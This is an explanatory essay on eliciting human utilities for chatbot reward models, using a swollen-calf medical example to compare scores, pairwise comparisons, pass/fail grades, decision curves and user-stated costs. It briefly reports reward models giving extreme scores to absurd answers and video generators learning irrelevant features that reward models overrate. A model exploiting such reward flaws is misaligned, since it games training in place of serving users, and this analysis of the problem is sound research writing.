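The usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot may also fail if some rewards are extremely large. Suppose a chatbot gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 replies, and the reward model scores it at a million. This adds 100 to the average reward, yet the chatbot's behaviour has hardly changed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that when extreme rewards are common enough, the average can rise without limit under any such penalty, however little change it permits. It proves that a different penalty prevents this under certain conditions. Capping the amounts annotators state is a simple precaution, but a reward model can still give an unusual answer an extreme score.

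### When an error of 0.05 matters

In the calf example, an emergency visit was worth 0.90 if the woman had only a strain and 0.95 if she had a clot. Suppose annotators overstate the first value by 0.05, perhaps because a visit sounds responsible. The ratio of the two costs changes from $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$ to $0.95/0.05 = 19$, and the probability of a clot that justifies a visit becomes

$$p^* = \frac{1}{19+1} = 0.05,$$

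down from about 0.095. The woman herself has a 20% chance of a clot, so she should go in either way. The error affects people whose chance is between 5% and 9.5%. At 7%, staying home is worth 0.930 and the visit 0.904, but with the overstated value the visit appears to be worth 0.950. Each such person loses 0.026 on average, and a chatbot with millions of users would send a lot of them to hospital for nothing.

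Now suppose annotators make the same error about a friend's leftover blood thinners. The pills are worth 0.60 with a strain and 0.50 with a clot, but annotators rate them 0.65 with a strain. The visit is still better in both cases, so the pills are never the best advice, whatever the chance of a clot, and the error changes no decision.

Training, however, leaves some probability on the worse answers. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 20$, the idealised chatbot recommends the pills about once in 800 replies with the correct values and once in 370 with the wrong one. So an error that would be harmless in a decision table more than doubles the rate of dangerous advice.

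An error matters most when it is large compared with the cost it distorts. A wasted evening has a cost of only 0.10, so overstating the utility of the visit by 0.05 halves it. The same error in the utility of a treated clot, 1.00 instead of 0.95, moves the threshold only from 0.095 to 0.091. Developers therefore need the most precision for small harms, which people find hardest to value precisely. If single answers were off by 0.15, as in the standard gambles from Beirut, developers would have to average 225 of them to reduce the random error to 0.01, and any bias would remain.

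### Is a number worth more than a choice?

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* tested whether scores, which can be turned into an order, contain at least as much information as comparisons. It used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each given to 100 people. About half gave a number for every item, and the others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices and counted the mistakes.

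| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
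| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, which suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between people. Some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The differences in error were smallest for the taglines and the photographs, and judging taglines is probably the task most like judging chatbot answers.

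A comparison gives less information than a number, so comparisons aren't necessarily better just because they contain fewer errors. The paper's theorem gives the expected squared error per item after pooling $n$ judgements of $d$ items. For single scores with noise variance $\sigma_c^2$, the error is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons with noise variance $\sigma_o^2$, it is $d\sigma_o^2/n$ times a factor that depends on how widely the items differ relative to the noise. Since both errors scale with $d/n$, the better method depends on the noise and the range of the items, not on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a fuller version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion.

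The theorem only roughly locates the line between where comparing is better and where scoring is better. When the noise in a comparison is as large as the whole range of the items, the theorem guarantees that comparing is better if $\sigma_c^2$ is more than 280 times $\sigma_o^2$, and that scoring is better if $\sigma_c^2$ is less than about a ten-thousandth of $\sigma_o^2$. Nearly every real task falls between these thresholds. The paper recommends a small trial of both methods on items with known answers, but utilities don't have known answers.

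The researchers also pooled five people's answers on three of the tasks. Comparisons ordered the items better than scores did on all three. They also recovered the sizes much better on the distance task (an error of 0.17, against 0.33 for scores), but results were close on the other two. The researchers had first rescaled every set of estimates to the same top and bottom values, as if they knew the range, which comparisons alone would not have supplied.

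Willingness to pay is neither of these methods, because the annotator sees two answers and puts a number on the difference. A standard calculation shows how many choices it takes to match one such number if both are equally noisy:

| True gap, as a multiple of the noise | Choices worth one stated amount |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 69 |

If the amounts are twice as noisy, the figures in the second column fall to a quarter of their values. A choice is then worth more than an amount for close pairs, but an amount is still worth 17 choices at a gap of 3. This suggests asking annotators to choose when two answers are similar and to give an amount when one is far better, provided the amounts aren't biased.

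Recent tests with language models as judges show why bias matters. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimates that a model's comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than its scores. But the comparisons were right only 55% of the time for the closest pairs and 56% for the pairs that differed most, which should have been easiest. The estimate assumes that accuracy rises with the gap, and these results give little support for that, though the last group had only 53 pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two older OpenAI models gave rival answers scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, on a ten-point scale. When forced to choose, the models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again, so a difference near zero would have been a better record of such pairs.

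*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a more serious weakness in comparisons. Assertive wording or extra length often led model judges to choose the worse of two answers, but had less effect when the judges scored each answer separately. If people behave the same way, comparisons could have less random error than scores but more systematic error, and a developer who measured only random error would choose the wrong method.

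A developer can also combine methods. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) use quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find promising items, then comparisons to distinguish those close in quality. This beat the few existing alternatives in simulations. The method is designed to pick the best few items, so it suits a developer choosing among answers better than one who needs to know how bad the worst answers are.

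### A few grades, or only pass and fail

With severity grades such as "trivial", "inconvenient", "harmful" and "could be fatal", annotators don't have to choose between $6 and $7. Fixed descriptions should also keep them from giving a missed emergency the same grade as a wasted trip just because they rated the two an hour apart. As with "much better", the developer still has to decide what each grade is worth. If "inconvenient" carries a penalty of 10 and "harmful" a penalty of 100, an annotator who is unsure which applies can change the penalty tenfold by picking one over the other. Agreement between annotators can also be very poor. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that graded AI-generated videos on several levels. In one trial, that project's annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict.

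Lian and colleagues ask annotators only whether a video passes or fails on one criterion, such as whether the movement is physically plausible. In a test with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail and 55% for comparisons. Some of that difference arises because comparisons seem to have allowed ties, which makes chance agreement less likely. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons, a smaller but still useful advantage.

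Pass/fail verdicts avoid much of the noise from close calls, but they don't record severity, so the borrowed pills and a needless hospital trip both fail. Lian and colleagues also pair passes with failures from different prompts, which would be risky for chatbots because a fatal error and a misspelt cover letter would both rank below every acceptable answer.

Ordinary training also doesn't control how the scores vary *among* the passes. A reward model can give some of them very high scores for an irrelevant feature, and the video generator then learns to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs of passes marked as ties. For a gap $\Delta$ between two such scores, the penalty is

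$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.02 when they are 4 points apart. This keeps the passes close together, at the price of treating an adequate answer and an excellent one as equally good.

Long checklists can bring back a preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which 90% of the checklist weight went to things an answer should contain, and longer answers met more of those criteria. Criteria about what an answer should leave out showed no such pattern. For the calf question, "doesn't recommend somebody else's medicine" is less likely to reward length than "mentions clots, muscle strains and when to see a doctor".

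### One threshold instead of four utilities

Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, compares diagnostic tests and prediction models using only one value judgement, the threshold probability for acting.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Her threshold $p_t$ is 10%, which means that she considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The value of a test, called its net benefit, is then

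$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The last factor converts needless biopsies into missed cancers, much as an exchange rate converts euros into dollars.

The same formula can compare two chatbots. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a swollen calf, and 200 of them have a clot. Chatbot A sends 180 people with a clot and 300 with only a strain to hospital. Chatbot B sends 150 with a clot and 60 with only a strain.

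| Threshold | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Send everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.164 | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| 9.5% | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.116 |
| 20% | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.000 |

A score of 0.148 is as good as finding 148 clots among the 1,000 people without any needless visits. A is better than B at any threshold below 11%, so annotators who answer 5% and 9.5% disagree about the utilities but agree that A is the better chatbot. The error of 0.05 in the value of a visit would not change the choice here. Decision curves have an advantage because they plot net benefit over a range of thresholds instead of relying on one exact figure.

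The method still requires value judgements, because someone must say which thresholds are reasonable, and the wording of the question could bias the answer. The threshold also depends on facts. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of patients. If it prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as a side effect, treatment makes sense for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 5%. An annotator who is wrong about how well the drug works will state the wrong threshold even if her values are clear. The method also covers only decisions about whether to act, so it can't be used to rank three cover letters.

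### Utilities stated when the chatbot is used

If users state their own utilities, the chatbot has to combine them with its own estimate of the probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small open models can do this. The models had about 2 to 12 billion parameters, a size an organisation might run on its own computers.

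The test works as follows:

1. The model reads a case, such as a student who has failed every first-year course, and estimates the probability of an event, here that the student drops out. The researchers average five estimates.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the same case with the costs of both mistakes. For example, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000.
3. The model states the probability again and decides whether to act. A missed dropout costs ten times as much as unnecessary support, so by the usual threshold formula it should act if the probability is at least 1/11, or 0.091.

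When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probability by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on its own original estimates, paired with the decisions that followed from them. Three of the larger models, trained to write out the calculation, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the problem was described in a familiar way. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new types of description. When a type of description, such as bets or insurance, was missing from training, models trained to answer directly still erred in 16–43% of cases. Three models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such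 descriptions than before training. That is a problem for chatbots, because a user is more likely to say "I can't face another night in A&E" than to state two costs. A useful check from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is to express one threshold as a probability, a ratio of costs and the odds of a bet, and see whether the model acts the same way each time.

The models also learned to notice when a cost was missing. Before training, models that answered directly correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11–43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85–99.7%. One model did worse when it had to both spot missing costs and make decisions, so the researchers passed complete cases to a second model trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this pairing gave the best results, handling 88–99% of cases correctly.

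Utilities stated at the time of use keep annotators' biases about outcomes out of the reward model and keep values separate from probabilities. But they lose the benefit of pooling thousands of noisy answers in a reward model. The woman with the swollen calf answers once, late in the evening and probably frightened, and her answer may depend on how the chatbot words the question. The training also doesn't make the chatbot's probabilities accurate, since Yamin and colleagues only taught each model to act on its own estimate. If her risk of a clot is 20% and the chatbot estimates 5%, it will still advise her to stay at home, even if she states her utilities perfectly.
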